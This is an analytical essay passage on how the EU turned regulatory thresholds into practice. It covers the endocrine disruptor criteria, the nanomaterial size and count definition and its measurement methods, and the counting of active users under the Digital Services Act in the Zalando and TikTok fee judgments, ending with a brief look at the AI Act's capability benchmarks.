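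The fungicide mancozeb was assessed against the criteria, and the Commission refused to renew its approval in December 2020. Mancozeb met the criteria for hormone disruption in humans, but it was also in category 1 for reproductive harm, which is a separate ground for refusal. The Commission had expected such overlaps, noting in 2016 that the EU had already banned many hormone disruptors because of the harm they caused, without needing to know how they caused it. The new criteria therefore matter most for substances that disrupt hormones but don't fall into another banned class. The Commission had to report on its experience with the criteria by June 2025 for biocides and November 2025 for pesticides.

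### Lobbying and unsettled science

Greens/EFA blames the delay on industry. In its account, the Commission had a nearly final draft when scientists close to industry wrote to demand an impact assessment, and Day then halted the work. The group relies on an investigation by the journalist Stéphane Horel, which *Endocrine Disrupting Chemical Wars* (Roger, 2017) calls "thoroughly documented". Roger, a legal scholar, reads the judgment as a reminder that strong private opposition does not entitle the Commission to change the level of protection that lawmakers chose. She thought the criteria proposed in 2016 showed that the Commission had not learned this.

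The Commission blamed the delay on the difficulty of the task. No country outside the EU had adopted legally binding criteria for identifying disruptors, and the EU was the first to attach legal consequences to them. Toxicologists also disagreed publicly about safe doses, and standard tests covered only part of the endocrine system. Hasty criteria might have banned useful products without good reason or led their makers to sue.

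But the science explains only part of the delay. The 2002 definition was 11 years old when the deadline passed, EFSA had endorsed it in February 2013, and the final criteria follow it closely. The criteria leave the hardest question, how much evidence is enough, to expert judgement and guidance, and the Commission could have done the same in 2013. It spent much of the extra time estimating the cost of each option, which the court held should not influence the criteria.

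The criteria were so contested because lawmakers had already banned hormone disruptors, and each scientific choice about how to define them helped decide which products would leave the market. The delay benefited makers of disruptors that the interim criteria missed and hurt makers of other substances that those criteria wrongly covered. Lawmakers could have reduced the benefit of delay by writing the 2002 definition into the regulation, to apply automatically if the Commission missed its deadline.

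## The EU definition of a nanomaterial

In October 2011 the European Commission recommended calling a material "nano" if at least half of its particles, counted by number, measured 1 to 100 nanometres (nm) in one or more dimensions. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre. The Commission started with exact numbers for nanomaterials, whereas EU officials at first had only interim hazard criteria for identifying hormone disruptors.

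No laboratory could apply this test to every material. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 18 October 2011 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2011) acknowledges in its preamble that different methods might give different results. It says that harmonised methods "must be developed" and that people should use the best available methods until then.

Very small particles can be stronger or more reactive than larger pieces of the same substance, and can behave differently in the body, so safety tests on the ordinary form may miss a risk. Regulators use the definition to identify materials that may need separate data or tests, not to determine which materials are dangerous.

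### Different definitions in different laws

The Recommendation isn't binding, so it has legal force only where a law adopts it. Cosmetics law already had its own definition, from 2009. It covers intentionally made materials that are insoluble or biopersistent and have an external dimension or internal structure of 1 to 100 nm, and it sets no minimum share of small particles. Manufacturers must put "nano" in brackets after such an ingredient's name on the label. The European Commission's *Review of the Commission Recommendation 2011/696/EU on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) describes which laws adopted the 2011 definition and which did not.

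| EU law | What it covers | 50 per cent rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetics (2009) | Insoluble or biopersistent materials, intentionally made | No |
| Biocides (2012) | Natural or manufactured substances | Yes |
| Novel foods (2015) | "Engineered" nanomaterials, intentionally made | No |
| Medical devices (2017) | Materials of any origin | Yes |
| REACH, the main chemicals law (amended 2018) | "Nanoforms" of natural or manufactured substances | Yes |

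Laws on pesticides, food-contact materials and animal feed don't define the term at all, according to BfR, Germany's risk assessment institute.

An insoluble pigment with 30 per cent of its particles smaller than 100 nm is not a nanoform under REACH, but in a face cream it could need the "nano" label. A soluble powder with 80 per cent of its particles in that size range could be a nanoform under REACH and still need no label in the cream.

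In 2012 the Commission planned to align the existing definitions. Officials responsible for food and cosmetics began to consider how, but decided to wait when the Commission started reviewing the 2011 definition. The review was due by December 2014 and ended in June 2022. The commitment to keep the 2011 definition up to date was therefore one reason the conflicting definitions remained in place.

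### Why counting particles is hard

Imagine a powder of 1,000 spheres of equal density, of which 600 are 50 nm across and 400 are 500 nm across. By number, 60 per cent of them are within the range, so the powder is a nanomaterial. Mass rises with the cube of the diameter, so the small spheres' share of the mass is:

(600 × 50<sup>3</sup>) / (600 × 50<sup>3</sup> + 400 × 500<sup>3</sup>) ≈ 0.0015

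That is 0.15 per cent, which an instrument that responds to mass can easily miss. Methods that use scattered light have even more trouble, because particles this small scatter light in proportion to the square of their volume. *How reliably can a material be classified as a nanomaterial?* (Babick, Mielke and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of 30 nm particles, which scatter about 1,300 times less light than 100 nm ones. Industry had mostly measured powders by volume or surface area, which predict, for instance, whether a pigment will be opaque. Babick and colleagues call the switch to counting particles "a paradigm change without metrological guidance".

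The Commission had a good reason for the switch. One 500 nm sphere weighs as much as a thousand 50 nm spheres. If the law required half the mass to be nano, a manufacturer could stop a powder of 50 nm spheres from counting as a nanomaterial by adding two large spheres for every thousand small ones. Under the number rule, the manufacturer would have to add more than one large sphere for every small one, which would make the powder a different product.

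Particles also stick together in clumps. The definition covers the individual particles in a clump because the clump can keep their properties. Titanium dioxide, for example, still absorbs ultraviolet light when its particles have clumped. But many instruments register a clump as one large particle.

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) assessed the available measurement methods for applying the definition in a report by Linsinger, Roebben and colleagues (2012). According to CosmeticsDesign-Asia's *EC report reviews measuring methods for nanoparticle sizing* (2012), the report concluded that no single method worked for all materials. The industry association NIA said it was easier to show that a material was nano than that it wasn't. Clumps and large particles usually push the measured size up, so a low reading is convincing evidence that a material is nano, but a high one may only mean that the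 instrument missed the small particles.

### NanoDefine's comparison of methods

The EU funded NanoDefine, a four-year project with 29 partners from 11 countries, to develop a way of applying the definition. The 50 per cent rule is easier to state than to apply. Leaving aside particles below 1 nm, it is a test of whether the median particle is smaller than 100 nm.

Babick and colleagues, who worked on the project, tried 14 techniques on 15 materials. For spheres of nearly uniform size, almost all the techniques that could measure them came within 20 per cent of the electron microscopes' median. Industrial powders were much harder to measure. For an ultrafine barium sulphate, electron microscopes gave a median of about 30 nm, dynamic light scattering gave 75 nm, and particle tracking, which follows the random motion of particles in a liquid, gave 200 nm. A company that used only particle tracking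 would have wrongly concluded that this powder was not a nanomaterial.

Electron microscopes served as the reference, but their measurements could be misleading. Kaolin, a clay, consists of flat plates that lie face down under the microscope, which hides their thickness. The microscopes gave a median size of about 125 nm, while a measurement of surface area suggested a thickness of about 48 nm. Results from the three microscopes were within 20 per cent of one another for only eight of the 15 materials.

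Surface area is a useful proxy because small particles have more of it for their volume. A sphere of diameter d has a surface of πd<sup>2</sup> and a volume of πd<sup>3</sup>/6, so:

surface area / volume = 6/d

Spheres 100 nm across have 60 square metres of surface per cubic centimetre of material. The 2011 Recommendation let a law treat any material above 60 as nano, but didn't allow a lower figure as proof that a material wasn't. The powder of 1,000 spheres shows why. Most of its particles are nano, but its large spheres add so much volume that it has only about 12 square metres per cubic centimetre. NanoDefine's tests on commercial materials supported a much lower limit for ruling materials out. No tested material with 6 square metres or less, the figure for spheres a thousandth of a millimetre across, was a nanomaterial.

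NanoDefine's *Final publishable summary report* sets out a decision scheme in two stages:

1. The laboratory screens the material with a cheaper method, such as surface area, a centrifuge or light scattering.
2. If the result is close to 100 nm or the methods disagree, the laboratory uses an electron microscope.

An online tool guides the user through the choices and returns "nano", "not nano" or "inconclusive". The project found that laboratories could reliably classify a broad range of industrial materials if the median was below 50 nm or above 150 nm. Between those figures, it expected even electron microscopy laboratories to disagree.

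### Laboratory trials, products and standards

NanoDefine invited more than 200 laboratories to try eight of its methods, to find out whether they worked in other laboratories, and 88 registered. Laboratories returned too few usable results to judge three of the methods. A centrifuge method for barium sulphate and a program that measures particles in microscope images both passed.

The other three methods used mass spectrometry to detect particles one at a time, including titanium dioxide in sunscreen and aluminium oxide in toothpaste. Their results varied by about 40 per cent between laboratories, while the usual limit is 20 to 25 per cent. Enforcement depends on tests like these. If an inspector's laboratory measured the particles in a sunscreen at 90 nm, the manufacturer's could easily get 120 nm. NanoDefine also failed to find a way of preparing pancake mix so that laboratories could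 measure the silica in it. Even with a perfect count, an inspector would have to decide what share of the particles must be small for a cosmetic ingredient to be "nano", since cosmetics law doesn't specify one.

NanoDefine proposed its methods manual to CEN's nanotechnology committee as the basis for a technical report. Standards bodies didn't adopt the project's individual methods as they were, because each gave detailed instructions for one material, whereas standards usually give general guidance. The project also had little time to refine its methods.

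The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that publishes guidelines for testing chemicals, also organised a comparison between laboratories. It considered seven of eight methods for measuring size distributions suitable for a guideline; single-particle mass spectrometry was again the exception, because it needed more tests.

Laboratories also need samples of known particle size to check their instruments. JRC (2025) announced two new samples, of titanium dioxide and barium sulphate, nearly 14 years after the Recommendation.

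### The 2022 revision

By 2022 the European Commission judged that methods existed for many nanomaterials, enough to meet regulators' needs, but that a universal method would probably never exist. It kept the size range, the count by number and the 50 per cent threshold. Several of its changes fitted the definition to what laboratories could do:

- Only solid particles count, and single molecules do not.
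- Laboratories count the particles inside a clump only if they are "identifiable".
- Laboratories may ignore particles that measure more than 0.1 millimetres in at least two directions.
- A material with less than 6 square metres of surface per cubic centimetre is not a nanomaterial.
- General rules for very thin fibres and plates replace a list of carbon materials, such as graphene flakes.

The word "identifiable" makes the rule easier to enforce, but it also means a company could benefit from using a poor microscope. The Commission says the word doesn't excuse inadequate methods, but it chose not to put a list of approved methods or a maximum measurement error in the Recommendation. It relies instead on guidance and on companies reporting how they measured. A company with a material near 100 nm therefore still has some room to choose a method that makes its particles look larger.

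The Commission also removed an option to lower the threshold to between 1 and 50 per cent where health, safety, the environment or competitiveness justified it. No EU law had used the option, though a French decree setting up a national register of nanomaterials included it. Non-governmental organisations objected strongly to its removal. ANSES (2023), the French health and safety agency, called the new definition too restrictive and warned that it could weaken protection of health and the environment.

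The revision didn't automatically change the laws that had copied the old wording. REACH still used the 2011 definition in June 2025, according to the JRC. To avoid this, the Commission now recommends that laws refer to its latest definition instead of copying the text. That would speed up corrections, but it would also let the Commission change a law's scope by revising a recommendation, without the objection period that a delegated act requires.

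### Where the 50 per cent came from

Critics say that the threshold has no toxicological basis, and the European Commission itself wrote in 2011 that there was "no unequivocal scientific basis" for any particular value. Its scientific committee had found no evidence for the 100 nm limit either, and had recommended a statistical test with a threshold of 0.15 per cent. Suppose a powder's particle sizes follow a bell curve with an average of 240 nm and a standard deviation of 50 nm. About 0.26 per cent of the particles are smaller than 100 nm, so the powder would count as a nanomaterial under the committee's threshold but fall far below the Commission's.

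The Commission set the threshold higher because the committee's figure would have covered so many materials. NIA reported initial estimates that, even at 50 per cent, half of all materials in use would count as nano. Australia set its threshold at 10 per cent by number, and a Swiss guideline used 1 per cent. An American reporting rule exempts substances with less than 1 per cent by weight in the range. The powder of 1,000 spheres would meet the Australian and Swiss thresholds but be exempt from the American rule.

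The Commission argues that the definition only classifies materials, and that other rules can cover risky ones below the threshold. In food, for example, EFSA has guidance on when a conventional material containing some nanoparticles needs a nano-specific assessment. This is reasonable where such rules exist, but in sectors without them, a material at 40 per cent gets no extra scrutiny.

The claim that the early number drove the science is also largely right. Before 2011, laboratories had compared their instruments almost entirely on ideal spheres, and few methods counted particles. NanoDefine took its target directly from the Recommendation. If the Commission had defined nanomaterials by their "novel" properties, an approach it rejected as hard to enforce, the project would have had no single quantity to measure. But the research also needed public money, and the value of 50 per cent mattered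 less than the decision to count particles and fix the size range, since a threshold of 30 per cent would have required much the same instruments.

The missing instrument mattered more for laws that adopted the definition early. The biocides law began to apply in September 2013, almost three years before Babick and colleagues published their comparison, so companies had to classify substances with methods that nobody had systematically tested on real industrial powders. REACH's requirements for nanoforms became mandatory only in January 2020, after NanoDefine finished its decision scheme.

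## Counting users under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million "average monthly active recipients" in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Two honest companies can count the same audience differently, even though websites count their visitors all the time and this threshold looks much easier to apply than one based on particle sizes. The Act lets the European Commission set a counting method by delegated act, but the Commission had not done so when it designated the first very large platforms in April 2023.

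On 3 September 2025 the EU's General Court upheld the designation of Zalando, a German fashion retailer that had complained about the lack of a method for counting users. A week later the same court annulled the Commission's decisions on fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the Commission had set out its counting method in the wrong kind of legal act.

### What follows from 45 million users

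A platform publishes its own user count, which the law firm Pinsent Masons describes as a six-month average, and the Commission decides whether to designate the platform. The extra duties begin four months after designation. According to the General Court's *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), the company must assess the systemic risks of its service and may have to redesign the service to reduce them. It must also pay for an independent audit, offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling, publish information about the advertisements it shows and give researchers access to some of its data.

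Each designated service also owes a yearly fee towards the Commission's supervision costs. The fee is proportionate to the number of active recipients, but it can't exceed 0.05 per cent of the provider's worldwide net income (€500,000 on a net income of €1 billion), according to the European Parliament. The Commission levied €54.8 million in 2025, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

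*ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, counts 28 designated services after the latest additions in August 2026. The Commission can also end a designation, as it did for the adult site Stripchat in May 2025. Stripchat's extra duties stopped four months later.

### Who is an active recipient

Under Article 3 of the Digital Services Act, an active recipient of a platform is somebody who asks it to host information or who is exposed to information that it hosts and disseminates. A visitor who only looks at a page therefore counts, even without buying anything or having an account. Under Recital 77, providers should, where possible, count a person who uses both the website and the app only once. They may leave out bots and other automated visitors if they can do so without extra tracking. The Act doesn't require providers to track individuals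 online, which protects privacy but makes the figures less precise.

Suppose 40 million people visit a platform in an average month, and 8 million of them use both a phone and a laptop without logging in. The platform's records would show 48 million visitors, or 50 million if 2 million bots also visited. Two companies with this same audience could therefore fall on different sides of the 45 million threshold, depending on whether they can remove the duplicates.

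These details make no difference for most designated services. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) lists Google Search at 364 million users. ChatGPT was designated as a search engine on 31 August and was the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). It would still qualify if its true user count were a third of the 159.1 million that OpenAI declared.

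Roblox, a gaming platform that the Commission designated the same day, is much closer to the 45 million threshold, with 46.6 million recipients. If one in 29 of them were a duplicate or a bot, the true figure would be below the threshold. The Commission publishes these numbers as companies report them, but reserves its view on how they were calculated. A company near the threshold therefore has some room to choose a method that produces a lower figure, though the Commission can ask for more information or use other evidence.

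### Zalando's 83 million visitors

Zalando sells its own stock and lets outside sellers offer goods on its site through a Partner Programme. The General Court accepted that only the Partner Programme was an online platform, because in its own retail business Zalando publishes only its own information. The question was how many people had seen information from the outside sellers.

In early 2023 Zalando reported about 83.3 million monthly visitors to its whole site, according to Courthouse News' *Court compels online fashion giant Zalando to follow EU's toughest digital rules* (2025). It argued that only around 30 million should count. Slaughter and May's *Zalando loses its challenge against DSA VLOP designation* explains that Zalando based the lower figure on the gross value of partner sales. Thirty million is 36 per cent of 83.3 million, so Zalando presumably multiplied its visitors by the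 partners' share of sales.

Sales are a poor guide to what people have seen. If 36 per cent of product pages showed partner goods and each visitor opened two pages at random, the share of visitors who saw at least one partner page would be:

1 − 0.64<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.59

That is about 49 million people, already above the threshold. With ten pages each, the share would be 99 per cent. The calculation shows how far a figure derived from sales can undercount users, although real shoppers don't browse at random, and someone who wants only Zalando's own brands might never see a partner's offer.

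The court didn't need an estimate of this kind. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025) explains that when Zalando and a partner sold the same item, they shared one product page, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen partner information, so the Commission was entitled to treat all 83 million as having seen it. To get below the threshold, Zalando would have had to show that more than 38 million of its visitors, or 46 per cent, had not seen it.

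In practice this works much like a rebuttable presumption, and a missing measurement counts against the company. That seems fair to Zalando, which designed the site and kept its records. It also gives shops that sell both their own and partners' goods a reason to put the partner goods in a separate section, where they can count the visitors and perhaps stay below 45 million. That would be partly regulatory arbitrage, but shoppers would also find out sooner whom they were buying from.

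### The argument about legal certainty

Zalando also argued that the rules were too vague to be lawful. Its chief executive, Robert Gentz, complained that the Commission had designated Zalando "on the basis of visitors" and other companies "on the basis of users", as Pinsent Masons reported when the case began. If he was right, the Commission had applied the same threshold to two different quantities.

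The judges replied that the term "active recipient" has to fit many kinds of service, from social networks to shops, so some uncertainty is unavoidable and doesn't make the law unlawful. They also rejected the claims of unequal treatment and disproportionate burden, because a marketplace with 45 million recipients can expose a large part of the population to dangerous or illegal products, and lawmakers could therefore reasonably rely on a simple count of users.

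This reasoning is convincing for Zalando, whose main problem was that it couldn't support its lower figure. It is less helpful to a service with 44 or 46 million recipients, which needs to know how to treat duplicates. Zalando said the ruling had failed to resolve the uncertainty about counting, according to MLex's *Zalando to challenge EU court ruling upholding VLOP status under DSA* (2025).

Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice on 13 November 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union* lists the case as under appeal. Brandstätter (2025), in *Zalando to argue EU court used ‘flawed definition’ in DSA ruling*, expected the company to challenge the definition used for counting and how the court had allocated the burden of proof. If the Court of Justice required the Commission to prove how many people had seen partner offers, the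 Commission would need Zalando's browsing records or a way to estimate exposure without them.

### A common method for dividing the fee

A rough count may be enough to show that a service has more than 45 million users, but a fee based on user numbers requires comparable figures. Amazon had published only that its store had more than 45 million active recipients. That was enough for designation, and Amazon did not dispute that it met the threshold, but nobody could calculate a proportionate fee from it.

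Inconsistent counts would also shift costs between companies. Suppose two platforms each have 100 million users and must share €10 million in proportion to their reported figures. One removes duplicates and reports 100 million, while the other counts every device and reports 150 million. The careful company pays €4 million and the other pays €6 million. With a common method, each would pay €5 million, even if it overestimated both audiences by a fifth.

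For the 2023 fees, the Commission applied one method of counting users to all the designated services, using data from two outside firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. It attached a description of the method to each company's fee decision. It explained that the companies had used different methods and sources, that some had claimed confidentiality, and that it had too little time to make their figures comparable.

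TikTok objected that the Commission should have used the companies' own figures or asked for more information. The General Court rejected this argument in *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025). The court found that nothing in the Act prevented a common method, and that the Commission had good reason to doubt that the companies' figures were consistent. The Commission could also use outside data, since the rules list reported figures, requested information and "any other information" without ranking them.

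TikTok won because the Commission had put its method for counting users in an annex to an implementing decision rather than in a delegated act. Article 43 requires the Commission to set out the "detailed methodology" for the fees in a delegated act. The Commission had adopted a delegated regulation in March 2023 with a formula that converted user numbers into fees, but the regulation listed only possible sources for those numbers. The court held that a fee proportionate to user numbers can't be calculated without a way of counting users, so the delegated act had to contain at least "sufficiently detailed elements" of the counting method.

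The difference matters because Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act. The European Commission says the 2023 fee regulation also went through a public consultation. The Commission left the counting method out of that regulation and added it later to individual decisions, so one of the most important parts of the calculation avoided this scrutiny.

The Commission offered several defences:

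- The annex merely explained its reasons. The court replied that a detailed method meant for every designated service was a general rule.
- A detailed method in a delegated act would need updating every year. The court pointed to recital 77, which anticipates changes in technology and markets and gives the Commission delegated powers for that reason.
- A delegated act might reveal business secrets. The judges noted that the confidential data were not in the annex either, so moving the method would not expose them.

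De la Vega (2025) explains in *General Court annuls implementing decisions determining the supervisory fee* that the Meta judgment, which concerns Facebook and Instagram, rests on the same reasoning.

### Why the companies didn't get their money back

The court annulled the fee decisions but kept their effects in place. It faulted how the Commission had set the amount but found nothing wrong with the obligation to pay. An immediate refund to these companies, and to others that might bring similar claims, could have left the Commission without money to supervise the platforms. The Commission also could not issue corrected decisions until it had a delegated act containing the method.

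The decisions remain in effect until the Commission has complied with the judgments, but for no more than 12 months after the judgments become final. The judgments are not yet final because the Commission has appealed both the Meta and TikTok rulings. It appealed the Meta ruling on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*. If it lost both appeals in March 2027, it would have until March 2028 to replace the decisions, which date from November 2023.

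The Commission has continued to charge fees under the 2023 regulation and does not appear to have adopted a delegated act on counting. Both appeals were still pending at the end of March 2026, as were nine challenges that companies including Google, Amazon and Zalando had brought against later fee decisions. All the companies had nevertheless paid their 2025 fees on time.

### When a threshold needs an official method

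The Zalando and TikTok judgments are compatible because the Act treats designation and fees differently. Under Article 33, the Commission "may" adopt a counting method for designation, and must decide on the companies' figures or other available information. It can therefore apply the statutory definition to one company's evidence without a general method. Under Article 43, the Commission "shall" lay down the detailed method for fees. A threshold can thus be enforceable before an official method exists, but a regulator that applies a general method must adopt it in the form the law requires.

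This gives the Commission a reason to keep deciding designations one at a time, which avoids the work of a delegated act and any challenge to its contents but leaves companies near the threshold unsure how to count. The fee cases may end this practice. The General Court held that "active recipient" must have the same meaning throughout the Act, so a method adopted for fees would be hard to ignore in a dispute over designation. Zalando could then get the official method it wanted, though one that counted viewers would probably still put it above the 45 million threshold.

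These rulings settle less outside platform law because they come from the EU's lower court, are under appeal, and interpret the wording of one Act. A court applying another law would first have to ask whether that law made the delegated act optional, as it is for designating platforms, or compulsory by a fixed date, as it was for hormone-disrupting chemicals.

The AI Act falls between the two, since it requires the Commission to supplement its benchmarks by delegated act only "when necessary". If officials attached a standard benchmark formula to every decision designating a model, developers could cite the TikTok judgment and argue that the formula should have been set by delegated act. It would be legally safer for officials to assess each model individually under Annex XIII. The phrase "sufficiently detailed elements" gives some support for letting officials update minor details by notice,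 but replacing a benchmark might not count as minor.

The Zalando judgment would only partly help the Commission defend "high impact capabilities" against a complaint of vagueness. A differently designed website could have counted Zalando's visitors, but a developer can't determine its model's capabilities from its records. It could run tests, but their results can differ by more than the model's distance from the threshold. A court might reasonably expect more guidance from the Commission before allowing a developer to be fined for failing to report such a model.
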